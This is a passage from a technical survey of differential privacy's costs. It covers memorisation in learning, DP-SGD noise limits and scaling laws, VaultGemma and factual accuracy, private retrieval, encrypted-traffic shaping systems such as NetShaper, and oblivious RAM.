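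Even a perfectly tuned private algorithm would lose some accuracy on rare cases. Feldman (2019) explains why in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, which models data as a mixture of many subgroups. Photographs labelled "bird", for instance, can be grouped by species and angle. Some subgroups have thousands of training examples and others have only one.

If a model can't predict a lone example's label from the rest of the data, it can fit that example only by memorising it. Feldman measures memorisation as the probability that a model trained with the example predicts its label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does.

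Whether it helps to memorise the only training example from a group depends on how common the group is. If the training set has n examples and the group makes up about 1/n of all cases, another member will probably appear among the next n cases, and the memorised label will help. If the group makes up a billionth of all cases, memorising the example barely improves accuracy. The algorithm can't tell from one example how common the group is, so to gain accuracy on the more common groups, it also has to memorise outliers that have almost no effect on accuracy.

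Fitting examples from rare groups improves accuracy substantially when the data has a long tail, meaning that rare groups together make up a large share of it. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 possible groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their group. An algorithm that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is itself about 15% if there are ten equally common labels.

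Differential privacy directly limits this kind of memorisation. If there are ten possible labels, a model trained without the example and with no other clue to its label will guess correctly 10% of the time. Under differential privacy, adding the example to the training data can raise that to at most 11% at ε = 0.1, 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2, ignoring δ. At ε = 8 the guarantee allows almost complete memorisation, though a model trained with DP-SGD may still memorise much less.

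Feldman's argument fits results that Papernot and colleagues published in 2017. A private training method reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, a set of fairly uniform handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% without privacy. On SVHN, a set of more varied photographs of house numbers, it reached 82.7% compared with 92.8%.

It is less certain how much of the loss the theory explains in other datasets. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether such results extend to more typical data, and adds that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features, a benefit beyond the one Feldman analysed.

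The loss also differs between groups of people. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained image and text classifiers with DP-SGD and found that accuracy fell much more for underrepresented groups. Their gender classifier was much less accurate for black faces than for white faces, and the gap was wider than in the same model trained without differential privacy.

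Everyone receives the same ε, but small groups lose more accuracy, which researchers trace to clipping and noise. A model tends to make more mistakes on a small group, and mistakes produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. A small group also contributes fewer gradients to each batch, so their sum is smaller relative to the noise.

### Does DP-SGD have a minimum noise level?

Ertan and van Dijk prove a lower bound on the noise DP-SGD needs for a strong worst-case guarantee. They assume that training makes one pass through the shuffled data in M equal batches. The attacker sees every noisy update, knows the sum of all the other clipped gradients in each batch, and tries to tell whether one particular record was in the data. That record's gradient is assumed to reach the clipping limit C.

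The attacker subtracts the known gradients from each update. If the record was in the training data, the remainder is pure noise in every step except the one that used the record. Otherwise, it is pure noise in every step. The attacker measures each remainder along the record's gradient, in units of the noise's standard deviation. In these units, the record shifts one of the M values by 1/σ. The largest of M values of pure noise is typically no more than about √(2 ln M), so a larger shift usually stands out.

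This leads to a choice. Either the noise multiplier satisfies

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or some attack achieves

true positive rate − false positive rate ≥ ½ · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

With 390 updates, the threshold for σ is 0.29. Below it, the attacker's true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at least 44 percentage points. The threshold falls very slowly as the number of updates grows, and is still 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion records in batches of 256. If the software samples examples independently instead of shuffling them, the threshold is the same but the attacker's minimum advantage is about a third smaller.

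The theorem itself doesn't mention accuracy, so Ertan and van Dijk tested what noise at the threshold does to real models. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, 25 passes through the data gave these results with shuffled batches:

| Batch size | Noise multiplier | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
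| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

These figures overstate the unavoidable loss. Ertan and van Dijk chose the optimiser settings for training without noise and used the same settings when they added noise, adjusting only the clipping threshold. The noise also provided almost no formal protection. With batches of 128 and δ = 0.00002, ε was at least 19.5 after one pass through the training data and at least 219 after 25.

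Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed attacker, not to the DP-SGD algorithm. The limit applies to the guarantee that DP-SGD can have when every noisy update counts as published. Better accounting can't remove it, because the proof consists of a working attack. But the attack needs information that few real attackers have, and someone who sees only the finished model may learn much less. Ertan and van Dijk suggest data-dependent guarantees, such as PAC privacy, as one possible way to avoid the limit.

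In practice, training runs with small privacy budgets already use more noise than the threshold, so it doesn't constrain them. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.61 is about three times the threshold for its 100,000 updates, although the comparison is rough because the theorem covers only one pass through the data.

### How privacy changes the best model size

Ordinary language models improve predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. McKenna and colleagues measured how this changes under differential privacy. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and at 18 noise levels. Each person contributes one sequence of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and δ is one in a hundred million.

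All the training runs used batches of 1,024. McKenna and colleagues then calculated which combinations of ε, dataset size and batch size would produce each level of noise. They therefore extrapolated their predictions for larger batches, assuming that the added noise matters more than the random choice of examples.

The best private models were much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations for training, the best size was about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens of text per parameter, but for privacy budgets between 1 and 10, the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000.

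More computing power also stopped helping much sooner. With 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss stopped improving at around 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. To reduce the loss further, a developer would need more people's data or a larger privacy budget. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take a billion people's data, 10²³ operations and a privacy budget of about ε = 10.

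Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was closer to the ratio for ε = 1 than to the ratio for ordinary training. Some published accuracy losses may therefore come from using the wrong configuration. In one comparison, a well-chosen configuration matched the best of three standard ones with a fifth of the computation.

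### VaultGemma and ordinary language models

Google used a refined version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, and the model's loss was within 1% of the prediction. Google trained the billion-parameter model on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles that it used for its earlier Gemma 2 models. Training processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or roughly 53,000 per parameter.

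The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It does not cover everything a person wrote, or even every whole document, since the software could split a document across several sequences. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately, so a sequence that appeared seven times would have a total ε of up to 14.

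The VaultGemma Team compared their model with Gemma 3 1B, a newer model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B (ε ≤ 2) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
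| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma Team conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. On HellaSwag, though, VaultGemma scores 9 points lower than GPT-2.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of privacy. Gemma 3 is from a later generation and was trained with a different recipe on different data. GPT-2 has 1.5 times as many parameters as VaultGemma and was trained on much older text. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to train a model with VaultGemma's design on the same data and with the same computing power, but without clipping or noise. A developer training without privacy would probably use that computing power for a larger model, so even this comparison would leave out some of the accuracy lost to privacy.

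In return, VaultGemma showed no sign of reproducing its training text. When the team gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it never continued with the next 50, even approximately, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models sometimes did.

### Do private models get more facts wrong?

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and used a second language model to check the claims. The score is the percentage of claims that the original Wikipedia article supports.

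Ramesh and colleagues compared VaultGemma with the same two models as before and with Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's data mixture, which removes one difference, but it has about twice as many parameters.

| Topic of the articles | VaultGemma 1B (ε ≤ 2) | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 43.2 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

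VaultGemma and GPT-2 did about equally well on science, even though the Wikipedia articles, which date from after 2020, were probably in VaultGemma's training data and can't have been in GPT-2's.

The study also includes a cleaner test that compares the same model trained on the same data with and without differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an ordinary model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 newer Wikipedia articles. The privacy guarantee covered each 512-token sequence.

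| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Private fine-tuning lost most of the small gain that ordinary fine-tuning provided. On AI articles, ordinary fine-tuning added 4.8 points. Private fine-tuning kept 0.9 of those points at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. On science articles, it kept about a third of the gain at both budgets. Most of the differences between private and ordinary fine-tuning are statistically significant, but the one for AI articles at ε = 16 is not.

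The automatic checker is imperfect, so human readers also judged 30 pairs of articles. Among those with higher automatic scores, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those from the private model (ε = 16).

This problem doesn't always show up in common measures of model quality. The privately fine-tuned models often had better perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, even though they got more facts wrong. The loss that McKenna and colleagues measured is closely related to perplexity, so their scaling laws may not predict factual accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models spread their predictions over more possible next words, which may make wrong names and dates more likely.

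In principle, a private model can still learn a fact that appears in many examples, because the guarantee for a fact weakens in proportion to the number of examples that contain it. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes through the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. The model trained at ε = 30 needed 60 appearances per pass, and models trained at ε = 13 or below learned none of the facts, even with 60 appearances per pass.

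That failure comes from DP-SGD with these settings, not from the definition of differential privacy. For a fact in 60 separate examples, a privacy budget of 13 per example allows a total of 780, which rules out almost nothing. A better algorithm or better tuning might therefore avoid the failure. The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency and a single clipping threshold.

### When privacy is worse than no data

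Retrieval-augmented generation lets a language model use stored documents as well as what it learned in training. The software gives each stored passage a score between −1 and 1 for its similarity to the user's question, then passes the best matches to the model. These scores can reveal whether a certain passage is in the collection. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) protects them by adding Gaussian noise and then moving any score outside the range to the nearest limit.

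Replacing one passage can change its score by as much as 2, so at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 9.9, about five times the range of scores. With this noise added, more than nine in ten scores end up at exactly −1 or 1, mostly by chance.

Razeghi and Rahimi tested private retrieval on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 40.2% correctly without any documents, 60.9% with ordinary retrieval, and 39.7% with private retrieval at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Across the models and settings they highlight, accuracy with private retrieval at ε = 1 was 0.5 to 6.9 points lower than with no documents, presumably because irrelevant passages misled the models. At ε = 10, it was 4.6 points lower than with no documents in one setting and 0.6 points higher in another.

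Each guarantee covers the scores for only one question, and further questions would use up more of the privacy budget. Protecting only the scores was enough for public Wikipedia pages, but a private collection would also need protection for the retrieved text.

The same method made face recognition much less accurate. With δ = 0.0001, one of the recognition models went from 99.7% accuracy at deciding whether two photographs show the same person to 92.1% at ε = 100 and 61.7% at ε = 20. Guessing would give 50%.

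Training loses less accuracy than this because each update adds up many examples, so the noise only has to hide one person's contribution to a large total. Retrieval works by singling out individual records, which differential privacy is designed to prevent. Each similarity score depends on a single stored record, so there is no total to hide that record in.

### What narrows the gap

More data is the most reliable way to reduce the accuracy loss, but McKenna and colleagues found that data, computing power and privacy budget have to grow together. If a developer increases only one of them, the noise in each update soon stops falling. For example, extra data does little if the batches stay small, and a small dataset limits the benefit of larger batches.

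Developers who lack enough private data can start with a model trained on public text and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. The model has then already learned grammar and common facts, so it has less to learn from noisy gradients. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning gradients are concentrated in a few directions, which may also help. In the experiments with GPT-J, private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model had already learned.

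Public training can make private training look better than it is, because a privately fine-tuned model may score well mainly from what it learned publicly, as GPT-J did on articles about AI. If the public text overlaps with the supposedly private data, the model may have learned the answers before private training began. Ramesh and colleagues avoided this overlap by fine-tuning only on articles newer than GPT-J's original training data.

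Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini make the more basic objection that "public" web data may itself be private. People's addresses or medical details can appear online without their consent, and a model may memorise them during non-private pretraining. Private fine-tuning does not erase them. The VaultGemma Team cite this argument and warn that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security, because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

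Private pretraining partly addresses the objection by extending the guarantee to the web data, but VaultGemma's scores suggest that it loses much more accuracy. VaultGemma's guarantee also covers sequences rather than people. If someone's address appears on 20 web pages, the combined privacy budget for those pages could be 40, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

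## What does differential privacy cost when it hides network traffic?

An observer of an encrypted connection sees one person's traffic, not a total over thousands of people. As with the similarity scores in private retrieval, there are no other records to average out the noise. Differential privacy must also protect the person's whole stream, and each additional second of viewing gives the observer more information.

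Noise makes a published statistic slightly wrong, but when it is added to video traffic, the viewer still receives the correct video, with more bandwidth used and some delay. A traffic shaper that adds 50 kilobytes to a transmission has to send 50 kilobytes of dummy data, and one that subtracts 50 kilobytes has to hold back that much real data.

In tests of the NetShaper system, a strong privacy guarantee needed noise of roughly 18 megabytes (MB) per measurement, for videos that typically use about 0.1 MB a second. But about a sixtieth of that noise was enough to defeat the best attacks that NetShaper's designers tried.

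### How NetShaper shapes a stream

Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *NetShaper*, describe a system that runs on two gateways, one near the viewer and one near the server. The observer sees only the traffic between them. At regular intervals, for example once a second, the sending gateway does the following:

1. It collects the data that has arrived for sending in a queue.
2. It measures the length of the queue and adds Gaussian noise to the result.
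3. It prepares exactly that many bytes, using real data first and dummy data to make up any shortfall. If the noisy length is negative, it sends nothing.
4. It encrypts real and dummy data in the same way and sends them. Any real data left over waits for the next interval.
5. It discards real data that has waited longer than a set time.

Suppose the queue holds 0.5 MB. If the noise is +0.2 MB, the gateway sends 0.7 MB, of which 0.2 MB is dummy data. If the noise is −0.3 MB, it sends 0.2 MB and the other 0.3 MB stays in the queue. The receiving gateway removes the dummy data and passes on the rest.

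The guarantee covers the sequence of noisy batch lengths. By the post-processing rule, it also covers the packets, because the gateway splits each batch into packets without looking at the real data again. The gateway's speed could still leak information, since preparing a batch may take longer when there is more real data. NetShaper therefore allots a fixed time to this work and waits if it finishes early. Sabzi and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer may occasionally overrun the limit, which breaks the formal guarantee, though they think an attacker would struggle to exploit this.

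*Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) credits NetShaper as the first system to treat hiding network traffic as a problem of (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Earlier methods had shaped traffic under versions of differential privacy without δ, but one needed a recording of the entire video in advance and another protected only single packets. NetShaper works on live traffic of any length.

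### Neighbouring streams and the need to discard old data

A network traffic stream has no obvious equivalent of one person's record, so the designer has to decide which streams should be hard for an observer to tell apart.

NetShaper compares two streams over a sliding window, which is five seconds long in the video tests. It counts the bytes that arrive from each stream in every interval and adds up the absolute differences between the two counts. Two streams are neighbours if this sum stays within a set limit in every window. The definition therefore covers timing as well as volume. For example, if one stream carries 1 MB in the first second and the other carries 0.8 MB in the next, they are 1.8 MB apart, although their totals differ by only 0.2 MB.

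Sabzi and colleagues set the limit for video at 2.5 MB, which covered 99% of the differences they measured between pairs of videos. The median difference was 1.63 MB. Streams that differ by more than the limit get a weaker guarantee, and at twice the limit, the ε for each measurement doubles.

The noise is determined by the sensitivity, which is the largest possible difference between the queues of two neighbouring streams when they are measured. Without a time limit on waiting data, this difference could grow indefinitely. If one stream brought 2.5 MB more than its neighbour every five seconds and the data stayed in the queue, the queues could be 30 MB apart after a minute. Discarding everything older than five seconds keeps the difference within 2.5 MB.

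Sending data never widens the gap between the two queues because, given the same noise, the longer queue sends at least as much real data as the shorter one, and the extra never exceeds the difference in their lengths. The sensitivity is therefore at most 2.5 MB, however long the video lasts.

Discarding data slows the application down, so the window has to be much longer than the interval between measurements. Otherwise, a few negative noise values in a row would make data expire.

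### The noise needed for a given budget

Sabzi and colleagues report that their system, NetShaper, must add noise with a standard deviation of 18 MB to each measurement to meet a total budget of ε = 1, assuming a sensitivity of 2.5 MB, four measurements and a δ of one in a million. At ε = 200, the noise is less than 0.3 MB. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) describes NetShaper as computing the minimum bandwidth and delay that a budget requires, but Sabzi and colleagues do not prove that every other method would need at least as much.

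A budget of 1 for every five seconds also adds up over a longer video:

| Viewing time | Measurements, one per second | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 8.92 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 38.8 |

The total ε grows more slowly than the viewing time, because the noise in different measurements partly cancels out the observer's gains, but it still grows enough to make the guarantee mean little. Sabzi and colleagues prove that ε-differential privacy limits an attacker's chance of picking the right video from n possibilities to e^ε/n. With 40 equally likely videos and ignoring δ, that limit is 6.8% at ε = 1. Above ε = 3.7 it exceeds 100% and rules nothing out, and by the same accounting the total reaches 3.7 after about a minute of viewing.

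Keeping the total at ε = 1 for a whole hour would take about 30 times as much noise as for four measurements, or about 540 MB of noise every second. That is more than the roughly 360 MB in an entire hour of video at 0.1 MB a second.

### What it took to defeat the classifiers

Sabzi and colleagues built their own attack, a neural network designed for sequences. They streamed 100 YouTube videos 100 times each from a server in Oregon to a client in Montreal and recorded how much data arrived each second. The network identified the video with more than 99% accuracy. An older attack was 85% accurate with 20 videos but 1% accurate with all 100. More recently, Witwer, Hasselquist and colleagues (2026) also report in *Dodge* that video fingerprinting is highly accurate in realistic conditions.

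The researchers then shaped the traffic of 40 videos and retrained both attacks on the shaped recordings, so that the attacker could adapt to the defence. They tried privacy budgets from ε = 200 to 200,000 per five seconds. The new attack, which had been 99% accurate on unshaped traffic, failed at budgets up to about ε = 1,000.

Sabzi and colleagues say that even ε = 200 is too large to offer a meaningful guarantee. It allows some outcome to be e^200 times as likely with one video as with another, a number with 87 digits. That budget covers only five seconds, and the same accounting gives a total ε of more than 7,000 over a five-minute video.

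This shows only that two particular neural networks, trained on 80 recordings per video, could not identify videos through noise of about 0.3 MB per measurement. It does not show that ε = 200 is safe. That is a lot of noise for a video that uses 0.1 MB a second, and it may be enough for most purposes. But a viewer who relies on it is trusting the experiment rather than the proof, and a better attack could change the result.

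The *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix* (2024), which accompanies the published version of NetShaper, repeats the finding that ε = 200 defeats the classifiers. The figures for noise and viewing time come from the 2023 preprint.

### How a cap makes a budget of 1 affordable

Sabzi and colleagues nevertheless used ε = 1 per window when they measured bandwidth and delay. Noise of 20 MB a second would normally overwhelm a small connection, so NetShaper caps how much it sends in each interval. With one-second intervals, the cap was 1.7 MB per video stream. The gateway applies the cap after adding the noise, so the cap does not weaken the guarantee for the content.

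The cap makes the gateway's output close to a coin toss. A queue of 1 MB is small compared with noise of 20 MB, so in more than 95% of measurements the noisy length is either below zero or above the cap. The gateway therefore sends nothing about half the time and 1.7 MB the other half, an average of about 0.85 MB a second. The observer learns little from what is sent because the amount of real data barely affects the odds of either outcome.

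As a result, segments reach the viewer with irregular delays. A segment leaves at the first measurement about half the time, at the second about a quarter of the time, and so on. Segments arrived well within five seconds on average, soon enough for smooth playback. But at these odds, about one segment in 32 would face five negative draws in a row, and with a five-second window its data would then expire. Measuring more often makes this much less likely but adds more dummy data. At ten measurements a second, the cap was 1.21 MB per measurement, which works out to an average of about 6 MB a second for a single stream.

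The observer can also work out how many streams are active, because the cap rises with their number. To hide the number, the gateway has to use a fixed cap large enough for the busiest moment.

### Comparison with a constant rate

Sabzi and colleagues report that NetShaper added about a thousandth as much traffic as constant-rate shaping did, for both videos and web pages. Most of that difference arises because, in their comparison, they sized the constant rate for 1,000 simultaneous users, while NetShaper's cap followed the actual number.

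The table shows the average traffic under each arrangement, calculated from their settings for a single video with one measurement a second. The last two rows allow for 1,000 streams, which hides how many are active.

| Method | Does the observer learn the number of streams? | Average sent per second |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping (typical video) | Yes | 0.1 MB |
| Constant rate for one stream | Yes | 0.34 MB |
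| NetShaper at ε = 1, cap for one stream | Yes | 0.85 MB |
| NetShaper at ε = 1, cap for 1,000 streams | No | 8 MB |
| Constant rate for 1,000 streams | No | 340 MB |

For a single stream whose existence is not secret, sending at a constant rate uses less than half as much data as NetShaper and gives perfect protection (ε = 0) for as long as it runs. However, the largest segments take five seconds to arrive, whereas NetShaper usually delivers them within two. When a link must be ready for many users but few are active, NetShaper uses about a fortieth as much data as a constant rate.

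NetShaper also does better when many streams share a gateway, because one draw of noise covers all of them. If 128 people are watching, the 8 MB of dummy data per second comes to about 0.06 MB per stream. By these figures, once a few dozen streams share the connection, NetShaper uses less bandwidth than sending at a constant rate matched to the number of streams. NetShaper needed 11 simultaneous videos, or more than 40 web connections, to add less traffic than Pacer, a defence that doesn't protect the client's requests.

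Web pages are smaller, but delays matter more for them. Sabzi and colleagues tested 96 pages from a medical website, each between 54 and 147 kilobytes, with a sensitivity of 60 kilobytes, a one-second window and ε = 1. Intervals of 50 milliseconds added the least traffic. Shorter intervals required more measurements, while 100-millisecond intervals lasted longer than many downloads, so the gateway kept padding when it had nothing to send. In a separate speed test with 1.4-kilobyte responses, the average delay rose from 30 milliseconds with 10-millisecond intervals to 77 milliseconds with 100-millisecond intervals.

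### Protecting a whole video at once

In an earlier study, *Statistical Privacy for Streaming Traffic*, Zhang, Hamm and colleagues (2019) tested whether the defence needs a formal guarantee. They recorded the first three minutes of 40 YouTube videos of basketball, American football, soccer and hockey, 100 times each, and trained five kinds of classifier to recognise the videos. Accuracy ranged from 75.1% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to 94.4% for a convolutional neural network, a type often used for images. Guessing would give 2.5%.

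They first tried adversarial noise, meaning small changes calculated to mislead one classifier. Changing each measurement by up to 10% cut the neural network's accuracy from 94.4% to 8.6%. But the changes misled other classifiers less, and a support vector machine, an older and simpler method, still identified 29.4% of the recordings. When the attacker retrained the neural network on altered recordings, its accuracy recovered to 90.8%.

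The defender can respond by calculating new noise against the retrained network. Zhang and colleagues continued for four more rounds, and the attacker's accuracy at identifying recordings after retraining fell each time, from 90.8% to 41.0%. Nobody knows a reliable way to predict the outcome of such repeated rounds. In a 2021 follow-up, *Defeating traffic analysis via differential privacy*, the same team used a stronger kind of adversarial noise that cut accuracy to 0.3%. Retraining raised the network's accuracy to 79.1%, even against new noise calculated to fool the retrained network.

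Zhang and colleagues then tested two methods with formal guarantees. The Fourier method treats the recording as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. It keeps only the ten slowest, adds Laplace noise to each, and builds a new pattern from them. This takes much less noise in total than adding noise to the hundreds of measurements in the recording, but the method can't start without the video's complete pattern.

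The other method, d\*, works on live traffic. It calculates each noisy measurement by taking an earlier noisy one and adding the true change since then plus fresh noise. It chooses which earlier measurement to use so that errors don't accumulate at every step, but the dummy data per interval still grew from about 0.1 MB to 0.8 MB over the three minutes.

Both methods reduced the retrained neural network's accuracy to 2.5%, no better than guessing. An attacker who also tried to filter out the noise, using the distributions of clean and noisy traffic, gained at most two percentage points. The table shows the settings that achieved this with the least overhead.

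| Method | ε as stated | Median extra data | Data arriving late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.5 | about 200% | at least 5% of the video in most recordings |
| d\* | 0.000005 | about 600% | under 1% in more than 80% of recordings |

"Extra data" is the most by which the shaped download exceeded the real one at any point, as a share of the video's size. A viewer would download roughly three times as much as normal with the Fourier method and seven times as much with d\*. The follow-up study added a simpler method, which draws separate noise for every interval and produced about 300% extra data. These figures are probably higher than necessary, because the researchers let the shaper request up to 1 gigabyte in a single interval. As with NetShaper, a lower cap would reduce the extra data without weakening the guarantee.

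Constant-rate shaping looked far worse in this study, adding between 4.1 and 15.7 gigabytes of data to three minutes of video. The overhead was this high because Zhang and colleagues set the constant rate high enough to carry the largest burst in any recording without delay, which works out to 180 to 700 megabits per second. Video players normally download several seconds ahead, so a much lower rate would be enough.

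Zhang and colleagues tested the Fourier method in practice by building it into a Chrome extension. Every second, the extension requested a random amount of video and audio from YouTube and stored the data until the player needed it. Videos ran smoothly after about three seconds of buffering. In a test with ten videos, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on which features of the traffic it used, compared with 10% for guessing. The method doesn't hide a video's length, because making a one-minute video look like an hour-long one would take an enormous amount of noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping videos of similar length and padding each to the longest in its group.

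### Protecting one event at a time

A defence can also use less bandwidth by giving a weaker privacy guarantee. *Network Traffic Shaping for Enhancing Privacy in IoT Systems* (Xiong, Sarwate and Mandayam, 2021) presents a traffic shaper for household devices such as cameras and sleep monitors. These devices send little data, but a single packet can reveal what is happening in the home. In the paper's example, a camera sends 270 bytes when it detects movement and 142 bytes when its owner checks the picture, while a sleep monitor sends 1,117 bytes when someone falls asleep.

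Two streams are neighbours under this definition if they differ in the size or arrival time of one packet. The observer should find it hard to tell whether the camera detected movement or its owner checked the picture, or whether someone went to bed at ten or eleven.

The shaper divides time into short slots. In each slot, it looks at the size of the arriving packet, if any, and picks the size of the outgoing packet at random from a table of probabilities. The probability of each outgoing size is similar for all arriving sizes. The shaper can split or pad packets, delay data in a queue, and send dummy packets.

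Suppose a device sends packets of only one size. In each time slot, the shaper sends a packet with probability 3/4 if one has arrived, and a dummy with probability 1/4 if none has. These are the same probabilities as in the coin survey, so ε is again about 1.1 per slot. Moving an event from ten o'clock to eleven changes two slots, so the total ε for hiding its time is about 2.2. If real packets arrive in only one slot in a hundred, the shaper sends about 25 times as much traffic as the device does.

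Most of the extra traffic is dummy data that hides when devices are idle. Xiong and colleagues found that heavier and steadier traffic needs relatively less padding and delay to protect, and that adding devices makes the guarantee easier to provide. For a given level of privacy, the household can choose between more dummy data and longer delays.

Setting both budgets to zero makes the output independent of the input. Xiong and colleagues show that the version with the shortest average queue then sends the same amount in every slot, which is constant-rate shaping. If the household cannot accept any delay, every slot has to carry a packet of the largest size. If a home sends 270 bytes in one slot out of ten and its largest packet is 1,117 bytes, only 2.4% of the bytes sent would be real data. In their tests, the differentially private shaper handled bursts better than shapers that ignore the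 input, because it can send more when more data arrives.

This approach has lower overhead because it leaves longer patterns unprotected. An active household produces more events than an empty one, so an observer may be able to tell whether anyone is home. Hiding that would require sending a lot of dummy traffic to an empty house, and Xiong and colleagues consider that overhead too high.

### What ε means in each system

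The budgets in these studies range from 0.000005 to 200, but a smaller number doesn't necessarily mean stronger protection, because each budget applies to a different pair of neighbouring streams and a different length of time.

| System | Streams that the guarantee makes hard to tell apart | How to read ε |
|---|---|---|
| NetShaper | Any two that differ by at most 2.5 MB in every five seconds | Applies to five seconds and grows with viewing time |
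| Fourier method | Any two of the 40 recorded videos | Applies to the whole three minutes |
| d\* method | Any two streams | Multiply by twice the distance between them in bytes |
| Household shaper | Two that differ in the size or time of one packet | Applies to one event and grows with the number of events |

The figure of 0.000005 for d\* is small mainly because traffic is measured in bytes, and the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The distance between two streams is the sum, over all intervals, of the differences in how their volumes rise and fall. Two streams 1 MB apart on this measure have an effective ε of 10, and two that are 20 MB apart have one of 200.

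The Fourier method's budget of 0.5 is much closer to a privacy budget in the usual sense, because it covers every pair of videos in the collection for the full recording. With 40 equally likely videos, it limits any attacker's accuracy to about 4%. But the limit applies only to those videos and recordings, because the researchers calculated the sensitivity from them.

The attacks also failed at very different privacy budgets (ε). A neural network was up to 89% accurate against the Fourier method at ε = 50, whereas attacks on NetShaper still failed at ε = 200. This doesn't make NetShaper four times as strong, because its budget is calculated as if two streams could differ by 2.5 MB at every measurement. Many pairs of videos differ by less, so the same noise hides them better than the stated ε suggests.

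An ε of 1 protects different things in a household shaper and in NetShaper. In the household shaper, it makes it hard to tell when one packet left the house, and an evening with 20 such events has a combined privacy budget of 20. In NetShaper, it covers everything a viewer streams in five seconds, as long as the alternative traffic differs by no more than 2.5 MB, but the budget reaches 8.92 before a five-minute video ends.

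## When is differential privacy cheaper than the alternatives?

Differential privacy always adds some overhead compared with no protection, but it can add far less than hiding a secret completely. To hide a size or a running time completely, a system has to make every case look like the largest possible one. Under differential privacy, it only has to pad the actual case by a random margin large enough to hide one person's effect. NetShaper therefore sends about a fortieth as much data as constant-rate sending would on a link that must be ready for 1,000 viewers but carries one. This saving requires a maximum far above the typical case and a comparatively small margin. Otherwise, complete hiding may add less overhead.

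### Hiding which records a program reads

Suppose a hospital keeps an encrypted database on a rented server. The server's operator can't read the records but can see which memory locations the hospital's program reads and writes. To list the patients with a certain diagnosis, a simple program reads each record and copies it to the output if it matches. The operator sees a write after some of the reads and so learns which patients have the diagnosis.

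Oblivious RAM (ORAM), which Goldreich and Ostrovsky introduced in the 1990s, hides this access pattern for any program. Path ORAM, a popular version, stores the records in a binary tree and assigns each one to a random path from the root to a leaf. To read a record, the software fetches everything on that path, assigns the record to a new random path, and writes the old path back. The operator sees only random paths. With a million records, each path has about 20 levels, so one read turns into dozens of reads. *Data Structures for Private Token Transfers in TEE-Based Networks* (2026) gives the overhead per access as proportional to log N for N records.

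ORAM doesn't hide how many memory accesses a program makes, and that number can also reveal secrets. Full obliviousness hides the number too, so the program must always run for as long as it would on the slowest input of the same size.

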